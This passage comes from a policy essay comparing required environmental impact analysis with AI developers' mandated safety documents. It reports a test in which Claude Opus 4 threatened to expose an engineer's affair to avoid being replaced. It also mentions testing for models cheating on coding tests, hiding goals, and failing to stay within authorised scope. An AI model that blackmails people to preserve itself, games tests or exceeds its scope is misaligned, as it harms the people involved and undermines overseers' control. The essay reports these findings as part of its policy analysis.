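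These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that agencies treat the process as a mere formality. But they depend on the agencies' own explanations, and an agency has good reason to credit the public generously, because a record of listening to the public will help it in court. That makes the 45 out of 45 look a little suspicious. However, agencies didn't mention the public when explaining nine of the changed alternatives, so they don't give it credit automatically. The study also doesn't show whether the changes improved the projects.

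Ulibarri, Scott and Pérez Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, found much less change. They trained a computer model to sort the sentences in documents from 27 California water and energy projects into seven subjects, such as water, habitat and climate change. They found no substantive change of emphasis between draft and final statements, although one would expect habitat, for example, to get a larger share of the final text if the public had commented mostly on it.

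Their result is compatible with that of Stava and colleagues because the two studies count different things. Suppose residents persuade an agency to move a wind farm two miles away from an eagle's nest. Stava and colleagues would record a changed alternative, but the final statement would still have about as many sentences on birds as the draft, so the California method would record no change. The California method also leaves out the appendices, where agencies usually put their replies to comments. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how much attention a subject received, not how deeply the agency examined it. Their study is good evidence that comments don't reshape the documents, but weak evidence on whether comments change the projects.

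Agencies may also give some people's comments more weight than others'. Ulibarri and colleagues review earlier research which found that agencies were more likely to reply substantively to organised groups than to individual residents. They also cite a 2013 study in which Hansen and colleagues concluded that an EIS had little effect on the final decision, but that the working group formed to prepare it had some effect. This is close to Taylor's account, in which the influence came from the people the law brought into the process.

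### What a comparison of drafts can't show

All these counts start from a published document, but many of the changes probably happen before publication. In *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom*, Gerrard (2009) draws on his experience as a lawyer who helped prepare impact statements. He believes their greatest effect is "on the people who write them, not the people who read them", and describes two ways this happens.

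Gerrard calls one of them the "near miss" effect. For example, a project team starts its environmental work, learns that filling a wetland would require a permit that is difficult to get, and moves the buildings to avoid the wetland. The other is the "tourniquet" effect. If only one or two impacts would be serious enough to require an EIS, the developer may eliminate them and do a shorter assessment instead. He compares this to a plea bargain and says that the great majority of projects go through the system this way. Those projects have no full EIS, so a study of EISs will miss them.

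An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose developers bring 100 plans to an agency. The early environmental work leads them to drop 20 and redesign 30, so 80 plans reach a published draft. Another 10, none of them among the redesigned ones, change between the draft and the final version. A researcher who compares drafts with finals will find changes in 10 of 80 plans, or 12.5%, even though the process affected 60 of the original 100.

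Studies can also overstate influence. A company that wants 80 gas wells may ask for 100, expecting to give up 20 when people object. The final statement will then show a reduction of a fifth, and the agency may sincerely credit the public, although the company got the number it wanted. Stava and colleagues would count this as influence, as would a researcher comparing predicted impacts. To detect the error, the researcher would need the company's internal plans.

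Nobody knows how common either error is, so we can't assume they cancel out. Even with perfect records of the early plans, it would be hard to tell whether NEPA caused a change. In Gerrard's wetland example, the developer moved the buildings to avoid needing a permit under the Clean Water Act. That law would have applied without NEPA, and the developer might have discovered the problem a year later and moved the buildings then, at greater expense. In that case, NEPA would deserve credit for saving time and money, but not for protecting the wetland.

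Comparing similar projects that are and aren't subject to NEPA, such as solar plants on federal land and on nearby private land, would help. The comparison would give only a rough answer, because the sites would differ in other ways and private plants face state and local rules. The records are also in poor shape for this work. Zapatka and Landau write that agencies have scattered their documents over many databases, often in formats that computers can't read, and that the national debate about permits has relied on "selective examples and anecdotes" as a result.

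## Which designs kept required analysis useful?

Several governments have tried to make required analysis more useful in ways other than changing its length. Some brought in outside experts or kept a monitor at the site after approval. Others moved the work to an earlier stage, rewarded developers for reducing harm, or kept the written plan out of the courts. All of these designs have supporters, but researchers have measured the effects of very few.

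### Experts who publish a verdict

Dutch authorities, like American agencies, must have an environmental report before they approve many large projects and land-use plans. Since 1987 they have also had an independent body, the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, to check the report. According to the commission's *Our work in the Netherlands*, its task includes reviewing the quality of the information and how the public took part.

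For each report, the Commission's secretariat picks specialists from a pool of about 300, and nobody involved in the project may serve. *EIA/SEA quality review in the Netherlands* (Laeven, 2012), a presentation by a member of the Commission, describes the review that follows. The specialists always visit the site. They show their draft advice to the authority and the developer, who can clear up misunderstandings but can't negotiate the wording, and then the Commission publishes it. This takes six to nine weeks. The specialists judge whether the report contains the information essential to the decision, but leave the decision to the authority. Their advice isn't binding.

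A Dutch authority learns of a gap in its statement while it can still fix it, whereas an American agency may learn of one only from a judge, long after the approval. One Dutch province, for example, planned a road north of Heerhugowaard. The Commission told it to study a route south of the town or explain why none was reasonable. The province studied two, and found that one wouldn't achieve the road's purpose and the other would do more environmental damage. When opponents argued in 2013 that the province had neglected the southern routes, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled against them. Opponents of American projects look for omitted alternatives like these, but here the Commission's experts had found the omission first.

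The court also relies on the Commission's silence. In a 2012 case, it accepted an environmental report based partly on seven-year-old documents, noting that the Commission hadn't objected to them. In the earlier model of the defensive writer, a clean review from the Commission lowers p, the chance that leaving out a topic will lose the case, so the authority can leave out a useless topic with less fear of a judge.

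This is how the design should work, but nobody seems to have checked how often it does. The Commission believes that judges usually reject complaints about reports it found complete and often uphold complaints about the others. *Doorwerking m.e.r* (Olde Wolbers, Oostdijk and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Dutch environment ministry, repeated this claim without testing it. Arcadis' *Milieueffectrapporten in Nederland* (2020), a study for the same ministry, also left out the court rulings because analysing them would have taken too long.

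There is also little sign that the experts make reports shorter. The Commission offers advice on scope before the authority starts its report, and this advice has been voluntary since 2010. In the sample studied by Olde Wolbers and colleagues, authorities asked for it in 26 of 40 cases. The Commission proposed more environmental topics or more detail in 92% of those 26 cases, and a further alternative in 19%. Authorities followed every point in 14 of the 23 cases the researchers could assess and some points in the other nine.

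Some of those authorities had defensive reasons. One municipality took the advice very seriously because it feared that ignoring it could bring down its zoning plan later. It was still partly protecting itself, but it did so by satisfying a reader who was better informed than a judge. Arcadis' review of earlier Dutch research found that most reports still contained unnecessary material, and that some writers had used the reports to cover legal risks, which made the text less substantive and more legalistic.

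### What the Dutch verdicts changed

Olde Wolbers and colleagues drew their 40 cases at random from 65 procedures completed under the 2010 rules. Half the reports contained all the essential information at first review. The share was 59% where the authority had asked for advice on scope and 31% where it hadn't.

Early advice may not be the reason for this gap. The percentages correspond to only about 16 of 27 reports and 4 of 13, so chance could produce a difference this large. Authorities that ask for advice may also be more careful to begin with. Report type could explain some of the gap too, if more of the authorities seeking advice were working on individual projects, because 88% of project reports passed, compared with 41% of reports on plans.

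The pass rate has since fallen sharply. *Monitoring mer 2021* (Onneweer, 2022) used the Commission's records to count how many reports lacked essential information at first review, and how many of the authorities' later supplements were still inadequate.

| Year | Reports reviewed | Lacking essential information | Supplements reviewed | Supplements still lacking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 70 | 67% | 25 | 24% |
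| 2019 | 48 | 92% | 15 | 40% |
| 2020 | 53 | 79% | 18 | 44% |
| 2021 | 87 | 91% | 18 | 67% |

The reports may have become worse, or the Commission may have become stricter. The law also changed in May 2019, when the Council of State struck down the national scheme for approving projects that emit nitrogen. This probably left many reports without an acceptable nitrogen analysis. Arcadis asked people in the field about the high failure rate, and about two-thirds saw the gaps and their repair as a normal part of getting a complicated report right. Arcadis also reviewed earlier studies, which suggested that many of the gaps were procedural.

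The government has been more positive. In May 2020 the minister told parliament that most of the reviewed reports contained the essential information (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2020). That could be true of 2018 if repaired reports are counted. The Commission passed 23 reports at first review and 19 supplements, so if all the supplements belonged to that year's reports, 42 of the 70 (60%) ended up complete. The same calculation for 2021 gives 14 of 87 (16%), though many authorities repair a report without sending it back to the Commission.

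A verdict is also less informative when nine in ten reports fail. If residents read that the Commission found a gap in their local plan, they learn almost nothing about how the plan compares with others, and they have to read the Commission's advice to find out whether the gap is serious.

Onneweer's study included interviews about 20 reports from 2021 that had failed and that the authority hadn't resubmitted. In 12 cases the authority said it had followed the advice fully, in four partly, and in four not at all. This is a good rate for non-binding advice, although lower than Laeven's 2012 figure of 90%. But in 11 of the 12 cases the authority didn't change its plan because of the added information. In the twelfth, it had to change the plan because the review showed that the plan broke legal limits.

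Some authorities that had rejected part of the advice did not seek a second review because another negative verdict would look bad and make the project harder to carry out. Publishing verdicts gives authorities a reason to write better reports, but it can also discourage them from having revised reports checked.

There is better evidence that Dutch assessment changes decisions than that the Commission does. Olde Wolbers and colleagues cite a 1996 survey of 100 projects in which developers and authorities said the process had altered the developer's proposal in 31, the authority's decision in 40, and at least one of the two in 52. In their own interviews, about half the respondents said they would have acted differently without the duty, including all but one of the private developers. Most of the officials who said so would have looked at fewer alternatives or studied the effects in less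 detail. "You feel that you are being judged," one respondent explained. These are people's own accounts of their motives, and several found the question hard to answer.

The Commission is fairly cheap. In 2011 it reviewed 130 reports on a budget of about €6 million, which also covered other work, so the average review cost at most about €46,000. Demand for its advice has depended partly on who pays. The Commission's *Annual report 2015* records a drop of about 25% in one year, after the law had made advice compulsory less often and authorities had to start paying for it. Yet in 2022 the Commission issued 65 advisory reports that the law didn't require, against 47 that it did. Authorities evidently value the advice, whether for its content or for the protection it gives them. Outside review of AI risk reports also raises the question of who chooses and pays the reviewers.

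### Someone who stays after the approval

The Ekati diamond mine opened in 1998 in an area of lakes and caribou range in Canada's Northwest Territories. The federal government made its approval conditional on an environmental agreement with the mining company. That agreement created the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency, a small non-profit which the company funds. Indigenous organisations appoint four of its seven directors, and the company and the two governments involved jointly choose the other three.

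The company does the monitoring. The Agency checks whether the sampling could detect the effects the company predicted, compares the findings with the predictions, and sends recommended changes to the company and the regulators. It publishes these recommendations along with their replies, but it can't fine anyone or stop the mine.

This gives the company a reason to care whether its forecasts come true. Under NEPA, a biologist who underestimates the number of dead tortoises may never hear about it. At Ekati, a group of specialists with no other client reads the counts every year and can remember what the company promised ten years earlier, whereas a regulator with dozens of mines to watch may not.

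The Agency has a very good reputation, and negotiators set up similar bodies for Diavik and Snap Lake, two later diamond mines in the region. But the best-known account of its success is by William Ross, a Canadian impact assessment specialist who was one of its directors. He knew the work closely but had an obvious reason to think well of it. Nobody appears to have compared Ekati with a similar mine that had no monitor, so we can't say how much cleaner Ekati's lakes are because of the Agency.

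The design is also limited because the body watches only one company. It can improve how that company counts caribou, but it can't work out the combined effect of several mines or make other companies change. The Bathurst caribou herd, whose range includes the mine, fell from more than 400,000 animals in the mid-1980s to fewer than 10,000 by 2018. The decline began before the mine opened, and researchers have suggested hunting, natural cycles and a changing climate as causes, as well as roads and mines. The body also depends on the company for its budget, although the agreement obliges the company to pay.

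### Doing the shared analysis once

Ten solar plants in the same desert raise many of the same questions about tortoises and groundwater. In a programmatic review, the agency first studies a whole programme or region. A later "tiered" review of one plant relies on that work and covers only site-specific questions. In the model, this lowers c, the cost of covering a topic, without making the agency copy a paragraph from another project that might not apply. The broader analysis also happens before anyone has spent money on a site.

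Zapatka and Landau compared how long different reviews of low-carbon energy projects took. The median tiered EIS took 593 days, and the median standard one took 1,087, about 16 months longer. They believe this is the first quantitative evidence that tiering saves time at the later stage. They also warn that the samples are small and that the two groups overlap a lot, so some tiered statements took longer than many standard ones.

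Tiered EAs, by contrast, took longer than standard ones, with a median of 734 days compared with 421. Zapatka and Landau suggest that the benefit comes when a tiered EA replaces a full EIS, which would save nearly a year. This is plausible, since a project that would otherwise have needed an EIS is probably harder than most EA projects. But tiered EAs also took longer than tiered EISs, even though an EA is meant to be the shorter study. This suggests that differences between projects strongly affect these medians, and that tiering explains only part of the gap.

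The 593 days also leave out the time spent on the first review. A programmatic EIS took a median of 914 days. If we treat the medians as typical, one programmatic review and one tiered EIS take 1,507 days together, 420 more than a standard EIS. With two tiered projects the total is 2,100 days, compared with 2,174 for two standard EISs, so tiering takes about as long as the standard process for two projects and less time for three or more. These totals count calendar days, not staff hours. A developer who arrives after the programmatic review is finished gets the full saving anyway, because they didn't have to wait for that review.

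The Bureau of Land Management and the Department of Energy started a programmatic EIS for solar development in six southwestern states in 2008. The plan they finished in 2012 marked out 17 zones with good sunshine and relatively few conflicts. In 2015 the Bureau approved three plants in the Dry Lake zone in Nevada after reviews of about ten months, which the Interior Department said was less than half the usual time. Some of that speed came from the plan's deliberate choice of easier land, so the tiered reviews look more efficient than they are.

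Only 161 of the 1,326 EAs and EISs that Zapatka and Landau examined (12%) were programmatic or tiered. An agency may not know where developers will want to build, and it must fund a large study before any applicant can share the cost. The analysis also goes out of date. Congress's 2023 amendments let agencies rely on a programmatic review for five years if circumstances haven't changed substantially, after which they must re-examine it. Opponents also complain that the agency calls their question too specific at the first stage and already settled at the second. Tiering works badly if nobody records which questions the first review left open.

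### A reward for reducing the harm

NEPA itself gives developers a reason to change their projects. A developer who promises enough environmental protection gets a mitigated finding of no significant impact and avoids a full EIS, an arrangement Gerrard compared to a plea bargain.

Avoiding an EIS can save a developer a lot of time. In Zapatka and Landau's data, the median standard EIS took 666 days longer than the median standard EA. The saving won't always be that large, because the projects differ, but even a few months could make it worthwhile to move some buildings out of a wetland. The incentive works only when a developer can bring the damage below the threshold for an EIS, though. It gives no reason to reduce damage that is already just under the threshold, or damage so large that an EIS is certain.

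A promise helps the wetland only if the developer keeps it, and there seems to be no national count of how often developers do. In Culhane's audit, agencies kept most of their promises to limit harm, but those promises were in full impact statements from the 1970s and mostly concerned the agencies' own projects.

Wetland permits under the Clean Water Act offer a rough comparison, since developers there also promise to make up for damage. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reviewed a sample of the Army Corps of Engineers' permit files. The Corps had required monitoring reports from the developer in 89 cases, but only about a quarter of those files contained evidence that it had received any. Developers may still have restored the wetlands, but without the reports the Corps could hardly have known.

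Starting in July 2024, the Council on Environmental Quality required agencies to plan how they would monitor any promised measures they relied on to avoid an EIS. The Council withdrew that rule with the rest of its regulations in April 2025, too soon to learn much from it. Agencies can still put the promises into permits and enforce them, but enforcement depends on an official visiting the site after everyone else has moved on to other projects.

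### A plan that nobody has to defend

Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires a factory that uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical to write a plan covering where it uses the chemical, how much becomes waste, and what it would cost to use less. The factory must update the plan every two years, and a state-certified planner has to approve it. The full plan stays at the factory, and the state gets a summary. The company doesn't have to carry out anything in the plan.

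This law can produce useful analysis even though it looks weaker than NEPA, since outsiders have less to read and the company can ignore its own conclusions. The company is the plan's main reader. If an engineer finds that a different solvent would save $40,000 a year, the company can make the change, and it gains nothing from 200 extra pages about solvents it doesn't use. Admitting that a process is wasteful is also less risky when opponents can't quote the admission in a lawsuit to stop the factory. In the model, L is small, so the writer can concentrate on v, the value of the analysis to the decision.

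Massachusetts also puts pressure on companies by requiring them to pay fees and report their chemical use each year, and the public can see those figures. The fees support a research institute at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and an office that gives companies free technical advice. The law makes results public, while under NEPA they often go unmeasured. Companies' analysis stays fairly private, whereas NEPA requires it to be public.

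The best evidence on laws of this kind comes from a 2007 study by the economist Lori Bennear. Fourteen states had required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. She used federal pollution reports from about 31,000 factories to compare changes in those states with changes elsewhere. Releases were falling across the country in the 1990s, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have made almost any law look successful.

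Factories under planning laws cut their reported releases by roughly 30% more than they otherwise would have, and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution in the first place. The effect was detectable for about six years after a state adopted its law.

Six years is a long time for a planning requirement to keep working, but that limit suggests the benefit runs out. Companies probably find the overlooked savings in their first plan and have few left to find by the fourth. Massachusetts seems to have accepted this, since it amended its law in 2006 to let experienced companies replace some of their toxics planning with work on energy, water or broader environmental management.

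The 30% estimate has weaknesses. Factories estimate and report their own releases, and the figure measures pounds rather than toxicity, so replacing a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a very toxic one would count as a reduction. States that passed planning laws may also have differed in other ways that reduced pollution. And a factory that uses slightly less of a chemical than the reporting threshold disappears from the data, so its releases appear to fall to zero. In a later article, Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. The thresholds were the same in every state, so they bias her main comparison only if factories under planning laws were more likely to drop below them. That could have happened, because the laws were meant to reduce the use of listed chemicals.

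The design may not transfer well to dams. A factory repeats the same process every day and can try a change next month, but an agency builds a dam only once. Using fewer chemicals also often saves a factory money, while protecting fish saves the agency nothing. The dam's neighbours also have a strong claim to see the analysis before construction starts.

### Was it the design or the courts?

The Dutch case gives only limited support to the idea that these designs did well only where people sue their government less than Americans do. Dutch opponents sue, judges cancel approvals, and the nitrogen ruling delayed projects across the country. Dutch reports also picked up some of the legalistic writing that critics complain about in the United States. The difference is that Dutch courts have an independent expert opinion to consider, and they usually take it seriously.

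In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency similarly gave draft impact statements a published grade as well as comments until 2018. But it was part of the same administration as the agencies it graded, and a good grade didn't protect an agency the way a clean Dutch verdict seems to. An American commission would therefore probably need some agreement from Congress or the courts about how much its verdict counts. Otherwise, agencies would have to satisfy the commission while still writing their statements to hold up in court.

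The Ekati case doesn't settle the question, because its monitor was negotiated when the company badly wanted an approval and Indigenous organisations had real bargaining power. A government that copied only the monitor's board of directors might benefit much less.

The planning laws are the best evidence that required analysis can stay useful even where people readily sue. They produced the clearest measured effect of the five designs, in American states. Those states wrote the duty so that the plan itself gave an opponent very little to sue over, without making their citizens any less willing to sue. This suggests that how defensively people write depends more on what an opponent can do with the document than on how litigious the country is, though it would take more than one good study to be confident of that.

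| Design | Problem it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expert review (Netherlands) | Authorities learn about gaps too late to fix them | Moderate that authorities repair reports; weak that the reviewers change decisions, despite a strong reputation |
| Independent monitor (Ekati) | Nobody checks the forecasts after approval | Weak; a good reputation and several imitators, but no comparison with an unmonitored mine |
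| Programmatic and tiered reviews | Agencies repeat the same analysis for each project | Weak to moderate; a large gap in medians, from small samples that leave out the first review |
| Mitigation commitments that avoid an EIS | Analysis alone doesn't oblige anyone to reduce harm | Good reasons to expect redesigned projects; weak evidence that developers keep their promises |
| Planning duty without a duty to defend the plan | Writers prepare for opponents instead of looking for improvements | The strongest of the five; releases about 30% lower for about six years, based on factories' own reports |

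## Do AI developers' required safety documents show the same drift?

Three American states and the European Union now require AI developers to write about the dangers of their most powerful models. Developers had begun most of this writing before the laws passed, in safety frameworks and in system cards, which are reports that accompany a new model and describe its capabilities, tests and risks. These documents are too new for anyone to audit their forecasts as Culhane did, but we can already examine the incentives the laws create and how the documents have changed.

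### What developers have to write, and for whom

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework on how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law addresses catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

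When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. The basic version has seven items, such as the release date and the languages the model supports, and would fit on one page. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. The company can comply by including this information in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

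New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is mostly the same as California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that late changes replaced much of the original text with California's. An early version would have required outside auditors, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a little more of developers than California's law does, because they must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects.

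New York's law also provides for someone to review the frameworks. DIGIT, a new office in the department that regulates the state's banks and insurers, will administer the law, and the developers will pay the office's costs. A research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but doesn't require anyone to review the frameworks.

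Illinois enacted its version, SB 315, in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the ten subjects and adds an annual independent audit starting in 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), this is the first such requirement in an American state AI law.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a framework and, for each model, a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It sends both to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public gets summaries at most.

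| Rules | Main readers | If the document is poor | Can outsiders sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal-use summaries | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Only the Attorney General can seek penalties; employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public; DIGIT | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
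| Illinois, SB 315 | The public; an auditor; the state emergency agency and Attorney General | Same as New York | No |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No general right, though consumer groups can bring some collective actions |

Wilson Sonsini points out that California's law, unlike those of the other two states, does not expressly ban private suits. All three laws also preserve other legal claims, so someone injured by an AI system could still sue for negligence and quote the developer's framework in court.

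### The safest promise is a vague one

The state AI laws put much less pressure on developers to cover everything than NEPA has put on agencies. If the $1 million penalty under the Act of December 2026 replaces the cost of a remand in the earlier model, hardly any useless topics are worth covering. A regulator would easily notice if one of the ten headings were missing, but few omissions within a section would be as risky.

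The laws penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so in this respect they are stricter than NEPA. But the developer writes the framework, and can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose one company writes that it won't release a model that helps novices make a dangerous virus until three outside laboratories have approved the safeguards. Another writes that it will "consider appropriate input from external experts". Both frameworks cover the subject, but a breach would be easy to prove only against the first company.

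Defensive writing under these laws will therefore probably make documents vague more than it makes them long. Impact statements were vague too, with forecasts such as that a dam "could adversely affect" the fish. New York requires detail, which should discourage vagueness, but the effect will depend on whether DIGIT sends vague frameworks back.

An early dispute was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that its wording had been ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when such a model could also work autonomously for long periods. Only the Attorney General could take the question to court. If that happened, OpenAI's lawyers would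 learn that a clearer sentence would have been harder to defend.

The frameworks were vague before any of these laws applied. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. These percentages depend on the graders' choice of criteria, and a framework could lose marks for omitting something its company does anyway. Still, they provide a useful baseline. As developers revise their frameworks, the scores should fall if fear of penalties makes them vaguer, and rise if DIGIT or the Illinois auditors demand precision.

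Europe's rules might produce documents more like those written under NEPA. The maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a hypothetical company with a turnover of $20 billion. That company should be willing to spend $50,000 covering a useless topic if omitting it raised the chance of the maximum fine by even a hundredth of a percentage point. In practice, though, the AI Office can ask for missing material before it fines anyone, and its staff know more about AI than a generalist judge knows about wildlife. A developer that expects to talk with a competent official has less reason to answer every conceivable question in advance.

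Some of the defensive paperwork will stay inside the companies. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) predicts that California's penalties will encourage "proactive compliance and documentation". The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide, advises developers to write a memorandum on whether the law covers them and to keep an "evidence file" of evaluations, approvals and support for their public statements. It also advises them to record who assessed each possible incident and when.

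Some of this paperwork is useful. After an accident, investigators will want to know who approved the release and what the tests had found, and a company that keeps such a file can tell them. But the law can't penalise a developer for hiding a result it never looked for, and a researcher who knows her notes may go into the file could become more reluctant to write down a worry she hasn't had time to check. A defensive agency might decline to study how blasting affects wildlife for the same reason.

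California's protection for employees works against this. A company may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Serge Taylor argued that biologists in the Corps of Engineers gained influence because outsiders could sue. Safety researchers at AI companies may gain some influence because they could report to the state, though the protection is much weaker for a researcher who only thinks a test was badly designed.

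The confidential summaries of internal risks may turn out to be the most candid documents because, as with the Massachusetts toxics plans, opponents can't quote them. All three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether they are candid.

### System cards have grown, but the laws didn't make them grow

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was 60 pages long. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 43 pages in February 2025. Its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, three months later, was 120 pages, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was more than 240. Anthropic's cards therefore grew more than fivefold in fourteen months, much faster than anyone has shown for impact statements.

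Not every developer's documents grew longer. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 in August 2025 was about as long as the one for GPT-4. Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, weeks after people had started using the model, and critics complained it was too thin to show what the company had tested. There is no official count of these documents like the one the Council on Environmental Quality made, so the evidence here is limited to a few examples.

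Most of the growth in Anthropic's card can't be a response to legal duties, because the card had already nearly tripled in length before California's SB 53 existed. Even now, the law requires only summaries, and a much shorter document would satisfy it.

The added material suggests a better explanation, which is that newer models need more kinds of testing. The Claude Opus 4 card included a long assessment of whether the model had hidden goals or would deceive people, and sections on its use of computer tools, its tendency to cheat on coding tests and its possible welfare. OpenAI had much less to report on these subjects in the GPT-4 card, partly because that model could do less on its own. To find out whether an AI agent will misuse somebody's email, a company has to run tests that weren't needed for a chatbot, and reporting the results makes the card longer.

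Some of those results were also embarrassing. In one test, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that an engineer was about to replace it and gave it emails showing that the engineer was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of trials, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. News outlets around the world reported this. No law at the time required Anthropic to run the test or publish the result, so a writer who only wanted to protect the company would have left it out.

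Companies also have less flattering reasons to write long cards. Length can make a company look careful, and a page of good benchmark scores is an advertisement. Long cards, like long impact statements, also make important findings easier to miss. A journalist with one day to read 240 pages may overlook a weak result on page 190. The summaries required by law could help if they direct readers to the worst findings first. Illinois wants its summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make them easier to compare across companies.

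### Do the documents change what developers do?

Like NEPA, the AI laws leave the final decision to the organisation that writes the document. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it reviews risks when deciding on a release, but it doesn't define which risks are too high.

Some evidence suggests that the testing behind the documents affects decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security and stronger safeguards than earlier models had needed, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's framework had set out this step in advance. The evidence was unclear, and a company that treated the framework as a formality could have used that as a reason to change nothing.

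OpenAI made a bigger decision in September 2026. It shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Giving up a flagship release is expensive, so the test results evidently affected the decision.

This is evidence about tests more than about required documents. OpenAI stopped before the release that would have required it to publish a transparency report, and it might have done the same without any law, to protect its customers or reputation. The decision does resemble one of Gerrard's "near misses", and someone comparing OpenAI's published cards would not learn of it.

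Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 suggests the opposite. In its earlier framework, Anthropic had promised to pause development of models for which it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise in version 3.0. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead.

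That argument may be right, but it weakens the hope that written frameworks would bind the developers who wrote them. The promise disappeared as the situation it was written for came closer. SB 53 allows a developer to make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the law then enforces the new version. OpenAI had already given itself a similar option in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

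The new Anthropic policy also added regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals, so the company now writes more about its risks but promises less about what it will do. Of all the evidence, this comes closest to the critics' picture of NEPA. One difference is that the reports may be a better way to find out how dangerous the models are than what they replaced. But readers can't infer from a more thorough report that the company is more likely to stop.

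### An older attempt to copy the impact statement

Before anyone required frameworks for frontier models, legal scholars had proposed algorithmic impact assessments, which borrow directly from NEPA. Under these proposals, an organisation would study an algorithm's possible harm and document its findings before using it for hiring or policing.

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst, a law professor who had earlier suggested impact statements for predictive policing, warned that profit and the wish to avoid liability would shape how firms carry out such assessments. Only the firm knows how its system works and what alternatives its engineers considered, so a regulator must leave it a good deal of discretion. Selbst expected that assessments would, at least at first, do poorly at their main purpose of making firms consider harm early enough to prevent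 it. He was more hopeful about a second purpose, showing policymakers how firms build these systems, which even imperfect documents could do. Over time, the duty to write them might also help create a professional culture that took harm seriously.

New York City tried a narrower version of the idea with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for race and sex bias every year, and to post a summary of the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit results from 18 employers, under 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13.

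The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and the employer makes that judgment itself. One that keeps a human in the process can conclude that the law doesn't apply and post nothing. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an applicant who finds no posted audit can't tell whether the employer decided the law doesn't apply, uses no algorithm, or is ignoring the law.

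The city didn't check very carefully either. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of its enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

The frontier AI laws avoid much of this difficulty. They apply to a handful of famous companies, and their thresholds for computing power and revenue leave less to the company's judgment. Large developers also have to register in New York and Illinois from January 2027. If one fails to publish a framework, journalists and rivals will notice within days. The comptroller's audit is more worrying for the next stage, when a regulator has to decide whether an existing document is any good. Selbst's point about discretion applies there too, because outsiders can't easily tell which tests a company chose not to run.

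### Safety cases, and the aircraft that was "safe anyway"

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has to reach a conclusion about safety, whereas a transparency report can list many tests without one. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft. In September 2026 OpenAI called for a rule that would require developers to make such a case before continuing a frontier training run.

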